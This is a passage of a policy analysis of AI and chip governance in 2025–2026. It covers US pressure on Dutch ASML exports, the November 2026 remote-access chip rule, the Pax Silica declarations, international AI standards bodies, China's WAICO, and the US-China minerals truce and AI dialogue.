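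The Dutch government says the US bill's reach over ASML's sales to China is unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). This objection is about who decides, and doesn't depend on whether a particular machine is dangerous. The Netherlands already licenses some immersion lithography machines under its own law. On 25 November its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that his government was focused on stopping the bill (Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The European Union also objected.

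ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, argued in October that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing machines. ASML has an interest in saying so, since it expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026, but some evidence supports the argument. Bernstein estimates that Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market grew from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to Hindustan Times. Sales to China also help pay for the research that keeps foreign toolmakers ahead.

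The growth in Chinese market share may show that the controls encouraged substitution, or that China was replacing foreign tools even while ASML was selling it large numbers of them. Moolenaar takes the second view and told a Dutch newspaper that Beijing would eventually use the machines to push ASML out of the market. Both views could be partly right, in which case the dispute is over whether a ban would set China back more in the next few years than faster substitution would help it later.

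Dutch critics point out that Washington asks ASML to give up Chinese sales while it lets Nvidia make some. Conditions published in the Federal Register (2026) in January allowed an American chipmaker to ship China up to half as many of an approved chip as it supplied for use in the United States. The complaint had lost some force by December, because Nvidia had stopped selling its licensed H200 chips to China and Congress was preparing to bar sales of the company's more advanced Blackwell chips for at least 18 months. These changes may do little to restore trust, because the Dutch had already spent years watching American firms get exemptions.

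### The defence bill

The sponsors attached their bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. A similar attempt in 2025 to give American buyers of AI chips priority over Chinese ones had failed after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. This time a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a suspected Chinese agent made lawmakers more willing to act. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the measure in the final package, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

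Congress had not yet voted on the package or released its final text, so it was unclear which deadline allies would face. Negotiators had softened the terms on servicing, so that ASML could maintain restricted machines with American permission instead of being banned from doing so. This concession will make little difference if officials refuse applications by default, as they do for high-end AI chips.

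Even if the bill becomes law, the Dutch may not treat the threat as final. Their trade minister has said the government would then ask the Trump administration not to enforce the law. As in Barrett's model, the United States might prefer to forgive the Dutch rather than punish them, because a quarrel with the only maker of EUV machines would hurt the United States too. Congress can make forgiveness harder by ordering the Commerce Department to act, but officials would still decide how to write the regulations and how strictly to enforce them.

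China could also punish ASML for obeying an American ban on servicing. IO+ reports that Chinese decrees adopted in 2026 threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

### The November 2026 rule

While Congress worked on chipmaking tools, the Commerce Department turned to chip rentals. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). Data centres outside China could generally sell this access legally.

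The Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule on 16 November 2026, effective three days later, that requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where American officials see an unusually high risk of diversion. About 40 countries already faced such a requirement, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in the five newly added countries if the exporters file reports.

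Under a separate provision that applies worldwide, exporters need a licence to supply any data centre that gives companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, access to more computing power than the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Linked data centres count together. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if an operator starts using them for Chinese customers. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

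American officials will judge applications from the five countries partly by how well each government controls its own exports and cooperates on enforcement (Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*). This gives each government a reason to align its controls with Washington's, as do the rule's threats. Washington can add more countries to the list, and if a country tolerates evasion, it may restrict imports from that country or blacklist companies there (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)).

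A few days earlier, Malaysia's trade minister had said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Those disclosures could be useful for verification, although it is unclear from the timing whether Malaysia was anticipating American pressure or wanted the information for itself. The US rule sent shares in two Malaysian data-centre builders down by nearly 20 per cent the next day, according to NextShark's *U.S. limits AI chip sales to four Southeast Asian countries*. Malaysia has approved about $95 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, and one analyst said that an earlier US chip rule had delayed the award of projects by six to seven months. The public can comment on the new rule until January 2027, so it is too early to judge how the five governments will adapt.

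None of the five controls a chokepoint in the chip supply chain, so they have much less bargaining power than the Netherlands. They can refuse to help with enforcement, but they cannot withhold anything comparable to an EUV machine. The exemption for American companies also weakens local support for the rule, because domestic data-centre firms face a burden that Amazon, Google and Microsoft can avoid.

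### Agreement or compliance under pressure

An ally will align if its own security gain and the American penalty it expects for refusing together outweigh its lost sales and any Chinese retaliation. As an invented example, suppose an ally would lose 3 in sales and 1 from Chinese retaliation if it aligned, and 5 from an American penalty if it refused and Washington imposed one. If the control improves its security by 1, it will align only if it thinks the chance of a penalty is above 60 per cent. If the security gain is 3, a chance above 20 per cent is enough.

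| Ally's own security gain | Chance of a penalty needed, if Chinese retaliation costs 1 | If Chinese retaliation costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 60% | Over 80% |
| 3 | Over 20% | Over 40% |

Both allies might adopt identical rules today, so the text of an export regulation does not show which kind of ally wrote it. But if a new president reduced the expected chance of a penalty from 70 to 30 per cent, only the second would keep cooperating.

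Dutch export controls reflect both American pressure and Dutch choices. American pressure preceded the Dutch refusal to let EUV machines go to China, which has held since 2019, as well as the controls of 2023 and the wider controls of 2024. But an American threat alone would not have produced controls with so many Dutch and Japanese limits on their scope. The EU added more chipmaking tools to its common list on 20 November 2026, two days after news of the Dutch complaint about the MATCH Act. The Dutch government seems to accept controls on the most advanced machines as its own policy and to resist extending them to older machines and servicing.

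Even that is uncertain, because the American threat never went away. Clearer evidence would come if the Netherlands kept a control after Washington relaxed its own version. The allies' reaction to looser American rules on AI chips is not such evidence, because ASML sells chipmaking tools, and the US restrictions on those stayed in force.

American pressure on allies has worked better for chipmaking tools than it did for the Soviet gas pipeline in 1982, partly because ASML depends more on American parts and partly because the Dutch share at least some of Washington's concern about advanced chips. If the MATCH Act pushed the controls well beyond that shared concern, the situation would look more like the pipeline dispute.

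Pressure can also make an arrangement less durable. A government that resents American jurisdiction has reason to help its firms replace American parts, though the MATCH Act's zero threshold would make it slow and expensive to escape that jurisdiction completely. Repeated changes in US policy, such as the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule, add to the problem because allies cannot rely on either the rewards for aligning or the penalties for refusing.

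If Congress passes the defence bill in December 2026 with the MATCH Act in it, the deadline for allies will fall between May and October 2027, depending on the final text and any extension. New Dutch controls adopted just before the deadline would reveal little about Dutch preferences. The number of servicing licences the Dutch government refused in the following years would reveal more, as would whether it kept refusing them after Washington lifted its own controls on Dutch machines.

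## Wider groups in practice: shared AI standards and supply-chain declarations

A few suppliers decide who can make advanced chips, and most other governments deal with them as customers. Many of these customers belong to wider groups that, since 2023, have produced declarations on AI supply chains, a code of conduct for AI developers and joint tests of AI models. These groups are easier to join than an export-control deal because they require much less of their members. Some members are countries whose chip purchases Washington is restricting.

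### What the Pax Silica signatories promised

Pax Silica is a US-led group of governments that want secure supplies of everything needed for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed its declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. The official text, in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), is about a page long and mostly uses verbs like "believe", "seek" and "encourage".

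Only a few passages come close to imposing a duty. The signatories will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, but they set no quantity, price or date and do not define a trusted partner. They consider it important to cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies" on sensitive technologies, so each keeps its own export rules, and a government that has none breaks no promise. They also intend to act against unfair trade practices "as appropriate", and each can judge for itself what is appropriate. The text contains no list of goods, no reporting duty, no entry test and no review date.

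A tougher wording also circulated. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* printed it in full as the declaration.

| Subject | Version in NE Global | Official text |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on suppliers | "Coercive dependencies" | "Excessive dependencies" |
| Protecting technology | Coordinated enforcement against "countries or entities of concern" | Cooperation on enforcement, with no target named |
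| Networks and data centres | "Only" trusted ones, free from control by countries of concern | Trusted ones |
| Unfair trade | "State-backed" overcapacity and the practices of third countries | Overcapacity, with no mention of states or third countries |

It is unclear whether any government signed the tougher version. A country with Chinese equipment in its phone networks can accept the softer one more easily, because it can keep buying that equipment. The Lithuanian Government's *Pax Silica Declaration*, which ministers considered in 2026, is almost identical to the official text, so a country that joins late takes on no more than the founders did.

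### Twenty-five signatories and a core of ten

Qatar joined in January 2026, followed by the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which Computer Weekly's *UAE signs Pax Silica declaration to advance AI-era security* counts as the ninth signatory. India signed in February and the Philippines in April. Ten more countries signed in the week of the group's second summit in June, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), and the European Commission signed for the EU. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, a timeline from an American technology think tank, puts the total at 25 by August. CoCom also began with seven members and took four decades to reach 17, but its members reviewed one another's sales.

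Published counts of the signatories differ even for the launch, for which Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* gives 11 instead of seven. The status of the Netherlands is especially unclear. The official list of December 2025 omits it, but the Lithuanian Government Chancellery's *Pažyma dėl bendradarbiavimo su Jungtinėmis Amerikos Valstijomis* (2026), an August briefing for ministers, lists it as a signatory. Its status would be clearer if signing changed what ASML could sell, but it does not, so the Dutch can attend Pax Silica meetings while they fight the MATCH Act in Washington.

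Taiwan takes part without signing. In January it was one of five non-signing participants, according to TAG24's *US declares Taiwan a "vital partner" as tensions simmer with China*, and it attended the June summit on the same terms (Focus Taiwan's *台湾がパックス・シリカ会合に出席 「AI革命の重要な担い手」＝米国務省* (2026)). This is probably because most of the signatories do not recognise Taiwan as a state and would rather not sign a diplomatic text alongside it. The Information Technology Agreement avoided this problem because Taiwan could join it as a separate customs territory. A compute agreement that required Taiwan's consent would need a similar arrangement.

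The EU's signature has a different weakness: the European Commission cannot promise anything about ASML's exports, because the Dutch government licenses them. The Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) gives resilient supply chains, better coordination with partners and new business for European firms as reasons to join.

At the June summit, 35 countries signed a separate text on AI policy, often called the AI Opportunity Statement. In the version published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, the signatories support "pro-innovation" regulation and plan to expand access to compute, encourage investment in data centres and explore joint exports of AI technology. Estonia signed it but joined Pax Silica only as an observer (Estonia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026)). The original declaration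 has 25 signatures, so at least ten governments must have signed only the AI statement.

Jacob Helberg, the US official who leads Pax Silica, said at the summit that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction" (The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026)). Thirty-five governments are now on record supporting this policy, which leans against any shared cap on training. But the commitment is weak because nobody has defined a pro-innovation rule, so a signatory can regulate as strictly as before and call the result good for innovation.

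A smaller group went a little further on 15 November 2026, when the original seven plus Qatar, the UAE and India signed the San Francisco Declaration. The full text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), defines the technologies and infrastructure that the ten governments want to protect together. They also resolved to set up working groups. The State Department has proposed five, on regulation, the use of AI in important industries, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and AI security.

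A common definition could help officials who screen exports or foreign investment. This one covers technology that "hostile actors" could use to gain a real military or intelligence advantage, or to put unfair economic pressure on the signatories. Two governments could apply it honestly to the same machine and reach different conclusions, a problem that a list like Wassenaar's largely prevents. The ten also did not agree on a name for AI. The Trump administration calls it "super intelligence", and a footnote explains that for some participants this means artificial intelligence.

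This core group does not include the Netherlands or Taiwan, so it lacks the dominant suppliers of lithography and fabrication. Membership also does not guarantee access to chips. Within a day of the signing, the United States extended its November licensing rule for advanced chips to Singapore, a founding member. Singapore may still get licences more easily than others, but it needs them despite the promise of access for trusted partners.

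China's foreign ministry objected to the declaration the next day. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and opposed exclusive groupings (Tseng (2026), in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). She announced no retaliation. This was milder than the Chinese ambassador's 2023 threat to the Dutch over their export controls, and it suggests that Beijing doesn't expect the declaration to do it much harm.

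### Money and projects

The State Department convenes Pax Silica, and neither of the group's declarations creates a secretariat. In March 2026 the department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, factories and chip supply chains. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), an article from the small American news site Bureaucracy Times, could not establish from public records how much of this money Congress had approved or officials had spent. Even the full amount would be a thousandth of the $250 billion that Taiwanese companies committed to American chips and AI in January.

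The most concrete project is a system for checking cargo in Panama. Companies would attach cryptographic proof of what a shipment contains, software would compare it with customs and shipping records, and trusted shippers would get faster processing. In August the State Department invited bids for up to $50 million each and gave applicants eight days to respond. By mid-November Bureaucracy Times had found no confirmed award and noted that the public listing showed total funding of zero. If the system works, it could also help governments trace smuggled chips, although customs officers would still decide under national law what to do about a suspicious shipment.

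The two governments plan a 4,000-acre industrial centre in the Philippines, which would be the first such site in a Pax Silica country. The framework agreement was still unsigned in November, though Philippine officials expected to sign it by the end of the year (*Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026)). Farmers and fishing communities fear being displaced, and a senator has asked for an inquiry into whether Philippine law can adequately regulate the project.

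Both projects are deals between the United States and one other government, as is the US-UAE AI partnership, which Helberg has promoted alongside Pax Silica. Although Pax Silica has many signatories, these deals depend on the United States. They could continue if half the signatories left, but would probably stop if the State Department lost interest.

Supporters see the looseness as an advantage. Helberg wanted something more agile than the G7 or G20, according to ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026), and few treaties could have attracted 25 signatories in eight months. A first text that requires little may also bring together officials who later agree on something more demanding, and the November declaration is some evidence for that. *Pax Silica can reshape supply chains for greater economic security*, a sympathetic article in The Strategist,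 still asks whether the group will change investment or just produce another well-intentioned declaration.

Critics who call Pax Silica vague have the stronger case so far. India's media at first treated it as a semiconductor group, and some observers called it a club whose insiders could enforce chokepoints, while the State Department insisted that it was mainly about AI (Carnegie Endowment (2026)). Nobody has published the conditions for entry, so a country can't tell what it must do to join or what would get it expelled. In Nordhaus's climate club, by contrast, every country knows the carbon price it must adopt and the tariff it will face if it does not.

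### Shared standards and who runs them

Governments have had more success with common wording and methods. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023, and the EU put almost the same definition into its AI Act. Nobody had to enforce this, because sharing a definition saves regulators and companies some trouble, as the theory of coordination would predict.

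Four groups have tried to agree on more than a definition.

| Process | Who takes part | What is common | Who works between meetings | Changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima process | G7 and EU; companies report voluntarily | A code of 11 actions and a questionnaire | OECD staff | About 20 organisations filed the first reports |
| Network of government AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | Ways of testing models | National institutes | Joint tests, but no known effect on a model's release |
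| AI summits | 28 countries and the EU in 2023, over 80 countries in 2026 | General aims; a company pledge in 2024 | Host governments; British staff for a scientific report | More companies published safety policies |
| BRICS statement | Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and newer members | A diplomatic position | Rotating chair | None visible |

The G7 published its code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. Among other things, it asks companies to assess risks before and after release, protect their models from theft and publish their systems' limitations. In February 2025 the OECD opened a questionnaire on how companies were following the code. Companies answer the same questions but don't have to give any particular answer. A developer can truthfully report that it has no threshold at which it would stop a project, and the OECD will publish the reply without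 auditing it.

The first reports, published in April 2025, came from companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese firms. The largest developers already published much of this information, so reporting probably changed their documentation more than their practices. It may have had a greater effect on smaller firms that had never written such a document.

The G7 has no secretariat and changes its chair every year, but OECD staff maintain the questionnaire throughout. The GATT similarly relied for decades on another body's secretariat. Using an existing permanent body is convenient, but it affects who can join on equal terms. China is not a member of the OECD and is unlikely to accept it as the body that maintains a common standard.

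The network of AI institutes comes closest to the choice between test methods A and B. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. In their first joint exercise, several institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1, and found that small differences in how they ran a test could change the result. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Governments need this work before they can rely on each other's test results.

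The network also survived a change of government in the United States, its most important member. In 2025 the Trump administration dropped the word "safety" from the American institute's name. In December of that year the network took a new name that refers to measurement and science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator, and the tests continued. Its narrow technical purpose probably protected it, as a similar purpose seems to have protected many of the organisations in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's study. That purpose also limits its influence. National institutes get access to unreleased models through their own arrangements with companies, and the network cannot order a company to delay a release.

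Declarations at the AI summits have gained signatories but set fewer specific tasks. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that recognised the risk of catastrophic harm from advanced AI. They also supported an international scientific report, which the British institute staffs. About 60 signatories backed the Paris declaration of February 2025, but not the United States or the United Kingdom. A year later both joined China and more than 80 other countries in a declaration at New Delhi, which focused on spreading the benefits of AI and whose commitments were all voluntary.

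The clearest effect came from a pledge by companies. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish policies by the Paris summit setting out which risks they would consider intolerable, and four more joined later. About a dozen of the 20 had published one by the end of 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had theirs before Seoul, so the pledge can explain at most about nine. Some of those nine companies might have written a policy anyway, to reassure customers or prepare for regulation. Even so, outsiders could check who had kept the pledge because it required a published document by a public deadline, which none of the governments' own declarations did. California has since made such policies compulsory for the largest developers, and the state's attorney general, unlike anyone at the summits, can take a company to court over them.

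In a statement on AI issued in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, the BRICS leaders called for a central role for the United Nations in AI governance, respect for each country's sovereignty, and fair access to the technology for developing countries. The statement sets no tests, reporting forms or deadlines, and BRICS has no secretariat to draw them up. It is useful as a guide to what these governments would demand in a larger negotiation. India and the UAE endorsed the statement and later signed Pax Silica, whose founding text does not mention the UN.

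### China's standing organisation

China, by contrast, proposed a permanent body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July 2025 (Gokce (2026), in *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founding members include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai, and its agreed aims are to promote cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair.

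The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing. At the conference that followed, he said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries", in a speech covered by KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue among governments on AI. Chinese officials support a central role for the UN, but American officials have told the UN that they reject centralised international control of AI.

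The United States and China each prefer the setting in which they are stronger. The United States and its allies hold most of the chokepoints in the chip supply chain, which gives them influence in a group of suppliers. Votes matter more in an organisation open to all, which favours China because most governments buy chips and dislike being refused them. At the Shanghai conference, President Xi opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI, evidently referring to export controls, and offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars (InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026)).

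There is also a principled case for China's approach. A country with no seat in the G7 or the institute network has to accept tests and definitions that others wrote. A standing organisation can translate documents, train officials and keep records for governments without their own AI institute, which a rotating chair rarely has the staff to do.

WAICO's weakness is that its members can do little about compute. The members named in the reports do not include the United States, the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea. Xinhua's summary of the agreement also mentions no budget, staff numbers or power over members. If WAICO gains a large staff, the statistics on formal organisations suggest that it could last a long time, but its survival would be little evidence that it had changed how anyone trained or tested AI.

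The two camps currently do little to exclude each other's members. Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica declaration in June 2026 and the WAICO agreement in July. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership at the Shanghai conference and said WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI. Kazakhstan broke no promise to Washington by signing both, because neither the official Pax Silica text nor WAICO's published aims rule out belonging to both.

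### Why states without chips join

Governments that buy chips have several reasons to sign. According to Lithuania's briefing for ministers, membership should attract investment, reduce risks for companies and help the country's laser and photonics firms enter the chip supply chain. President Marcos of the Philippines cited jobs, technology and training when he defended the industrial centre, according to *Pax Silica could boost Taiwan-Philippines tech ties, Taiwan trade chief says* (2026). The UAE has energy and capital but needs a dependable supply of American chips for the large data centres it wants.

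India wants to be consulted on these agreements as well as supplied with chips. Its absence from the first group of Pax Silica signatories caused complaints at home, and it joined in the same week that it hosted the New Delhi summit. It also held the BRICS chair in 2026. As a large market with many software engineers, India has something to offer both camps, and it gains more from keeping both interested than from committing to either. It controls no supply-chain chokepoint that it could use to punish them, so its strongest threat is to take its business and its data centres elsewhere.

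Governments sign these declarations largely because they lose little by doing so. Suppose a government thinks that signing might bring an investment worth 10, and that the only drawback is Chinese displeasure, which it counts as a loss of 0.2. It will sign if it sees more than a 2 per cent chance of the investment. If signing also required it to turn away Chinese tenants from its data centres, at a loss of 1, the chance would have to be above 12 per cent. If those tenants were worth 4, it would have to be above 42 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a group open to many buyers will tend to keep its duties light, as in Barrett's model of large coalitions that achieve little.

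Buyer countries can readily agree to faster customs checks, a common test or more investment, because these make it easier to get and use AI. A cap on training would fall hardest on the few countries with large developers, so many buyers could accept it without losing anything, but they would object if rich countries also used it to ration chips. A ban on sales to third countries would require buyers to give up business for a security gain that many of them don't share.

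Buyers have information that suppliers lack about where chips go after the first sale. Customs officers in Singapore or Panama see the shipments, and local regulators can ask data centres how much power they use and who their tenants are. A supplier could offer predictable licences in return for those records. The November rule moves partly in that direction by linking licences to local enforcement, but Washington set the terms on its own and can change them without buyers' consent. A buyer that shared its records in exchange for chips would want assurance that the licences would continue, and neither Pax Silica declaration provides it.

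## Rivals in practice: the United States and China since 2024

The United States leads Pax Silica and China hosts WAICO, so the two rivals do most of their bargaining directly with each other, in two sets of talks. In the trade talks, they have suspended tariffs, controls on minerals and one export-control rule for fixed periods. In the AI talks, they have agreed to discuss risks and warn each other about serious incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has led the American side in both, but he and his colleagues have kept chip controls off the AI agenda.

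### Minerals in exchange for an export rule

In December 2024, after the Biden administration widened its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States and tightened its checks on graphite. It also barred sales to the American military of any item with both civil and military uses. China imposed controls on seven rare earth elements in April 2025, when President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world.

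The dispute peaked in autumn 2025. The United States extended the export restrictions of its Entity List to companies at least half owned by a listed firm. China responded on 9 October with much broader controls on rare earths, and Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on all Chinese goods. Negotiators met in Kuala Lumpur to avert the tariff, and Trump and President Xi approved the resulting deal in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October.

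Each government agreed to suspend measures that hurt the other. Fox Business's *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China* gives the American list of terms, which also includes Chinese purchases of soybeans and a pause in US action against Chinese shipbuilders. The terms were all originally set to last about a year.

| Suspended measure | Suspended by | First end date | New end date |
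|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, with stricter checks on graphite | China | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |
| Rare earth controls of 9 October 2025 | China | November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| Higher "reciprocal" tariffs | United States | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| Entity List rule on half-owned affiliates | United States | 10 November 2026 | Probably 10 January 2027, with the rest of the truce |

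The affiliates rule, an export control that Washington suspended partly to get minerals, is the item most relevant to compute. American officials are therefore willing to bargain over some export controls, though they suspended only a recent rule and kept the older limits on advanced chips. Josh Lipsky, an economist at the Atlantic Council, wrote that many of the gains merely returned the two countries to where they had been before that spring's trade war (Lipsky, Kroenig and colleagues, in *What does the Trump-Xi meeting mean for trade, technology, security, and beyond?*).

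In September 2026 the two leaders extended the truce by two months, to 10 January 2027. The suspension of the minerals ban was due to end on 27 November, but on 24 November China's Commerce Ministry extended it by two months as well. The clause on military buyers was never suspended and remains in force (Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026)). Civilian buyers still need Chinese licences. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund reads the decision as a longer pause in the measures aimed at the United States, not as the end of China's control system (VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026)).

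### Why the truce runs for a few months at a time

Both sides keep the truce because each can quickly hurt the other. China could stop exporting minerals that American chip and weapons makers need, and the United States could raise tariffs and blacklist thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. The truce needs no inspectors because companies would notice a stopped shipment or a higher tariff almost at once. A training run that secretly broke an agreement on AI would be much harder to notice.

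Short suspensions make the threats easier to use. A government can revoke a suspension at any time, but it then has to announce a hostile act. If the suspension has an end date, the restriction returns unless the government renews the suspension. This gives the other side a reason to behave well as the date approaches and to offer something for a renewal. Melanie Hart, another Atlantic Council expert, argued in 2025 that Beijing was using the timing to its advantage.

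Expectations about future bargaining power also favor a short deal. After Busan, Bessent told the Financial Times that China's leverage over rare earths would last 12 to 24 months at most, according to Euro2day's *Mπέσεντ*, a report in Greek. If he was right, that leverage will be gone by October 2027. A government that expects its rival to weaken wants a short deal now and a better one later. The rival might prefer a long deal, but neither government can make the truce last longer than the other will accept.

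A truce can weaken the threats that sustain it. Suppose American factories use 10 tonnes of a mineral a month and can buy 15 while the ban is suspended. After a year they would hold 60 tonnes, and a new ban would take six months to hurt them. Slow Chinese licensing limits such stockpiling and keeps American buyers dependent, whether or not Beijing intends it. In September the White House was still trying to get shipments of rare earths and other critical minerals back to "appropriate levels", according to its fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

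The drawback is that every renewal can fail. Six two-month renewals in a row must each have about a 98 per cent chance of success to match one yearly renewal with a 90 per cent chance. Trump seemed relaxed about this in 2025. He expected to renegotiate every year and thought the deal would last well beyond the first. But The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025) noted that several informal deals between the two governments had already collapsed that year because the two sides disagreed about the terms.

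China kept to the truce in November 2026 despite a new US chip restriction. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were to meet in Shenzhen, Washington restricted Chinese firms' access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. China's Commerce Ministry said the rule violated the leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures, but eight days later it extended its suspension of the minerals ban. It probably held back partly because a new ban would have put China's tariff relief at risk. Beijing may also have hoped that Trump would soften the rule. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that the extension came hours after Trump had helped restore Jensen Huang, an opponent of strict chip controls, as head of Nvidia. The day after the extension, Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods over excess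 manufacturing capacity, and China again reserved the right to respond.

### Selling chips for money

The United States has continued to make decisions on chip sales to China during the truce, but these have not become part of it. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume selling lower-end AI chips there in exchange for 15 per cent of the revenue. Nvidia's chip was the H20, which it had designed to comply with earlier controls. Bessent called the arrangement a possible model for other industries. By then Beijing was reportedly urging Chinese companies to avoid the H20, and Bessent took this as a sign that it was worried Nvidia's chips would become the standard in China (Business Standard's *Nvidia, AMD China revenue deal could be model for others, says Bessent* (2025)).

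Before the Busan meeting, reports said Trump might allow sales of Blackwell, Nvidia's much more powerful generation of chips. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said afterwards that the leaders had not specifically discussed it and that Nvidia would have to hold its own talks with Chinese officials. Washington later approved sales of the H200, a chip between the two in power, in return for a quarter of the proceeds. By May 2026 it had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy it. When reporters asked Bessent about those approvals during a summit in Beijing, he said he knew nothing about them and that the Commerce Department made such decisions (AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*).

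In November 2026 Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, although China would then make its own. He suggested in a television interview that China might get Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. In his cabinet, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured sales while Bessent takes a harder line, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

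Washington has therefore already exchanged chips for a share of revenue, but not for limits on how the buyers train AI. It has also restricted the H20, then permitted it, then approved a better chip, and then tightened access to rented chips. After these changes, Chinese planners would probably discount any promise of supply that lasted longer than one delivery.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The AI talks began under President Biden in May 2024, when American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss the risks of advanced AI. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about US restrictions on their technology, so chips were a grievance from the start. The officials issued no joint statement and never met again in that format. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed in Peru that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. It was unclear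 at the time whether more talks would follow (Pravda's *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia*, in Slovak).

Xi named AI as a possible area of cooperation at Busan, and it came up again at the Beijing summit of May 2026, just after Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed serious weaknesses in widely used software. Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices, mainly to keep the most powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. Five days later, China's foreign ministry instead described the outcome as an agreement to hold a dialogue between the two governments (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). Neither account included a date or an agenda.

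Formal preparations lasted through the summer. In September the two countries' trade teams discussed AI at consultations in New York, and at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington each government published its own list of results. The American wording below comes from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and Tulsa Today. The Chinese wording comes from Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), which carries a Xinhua report.

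| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-US AI dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November |
| Warnings | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
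| Minerals | Continued work on American concerns about shortages | No mention in the report |

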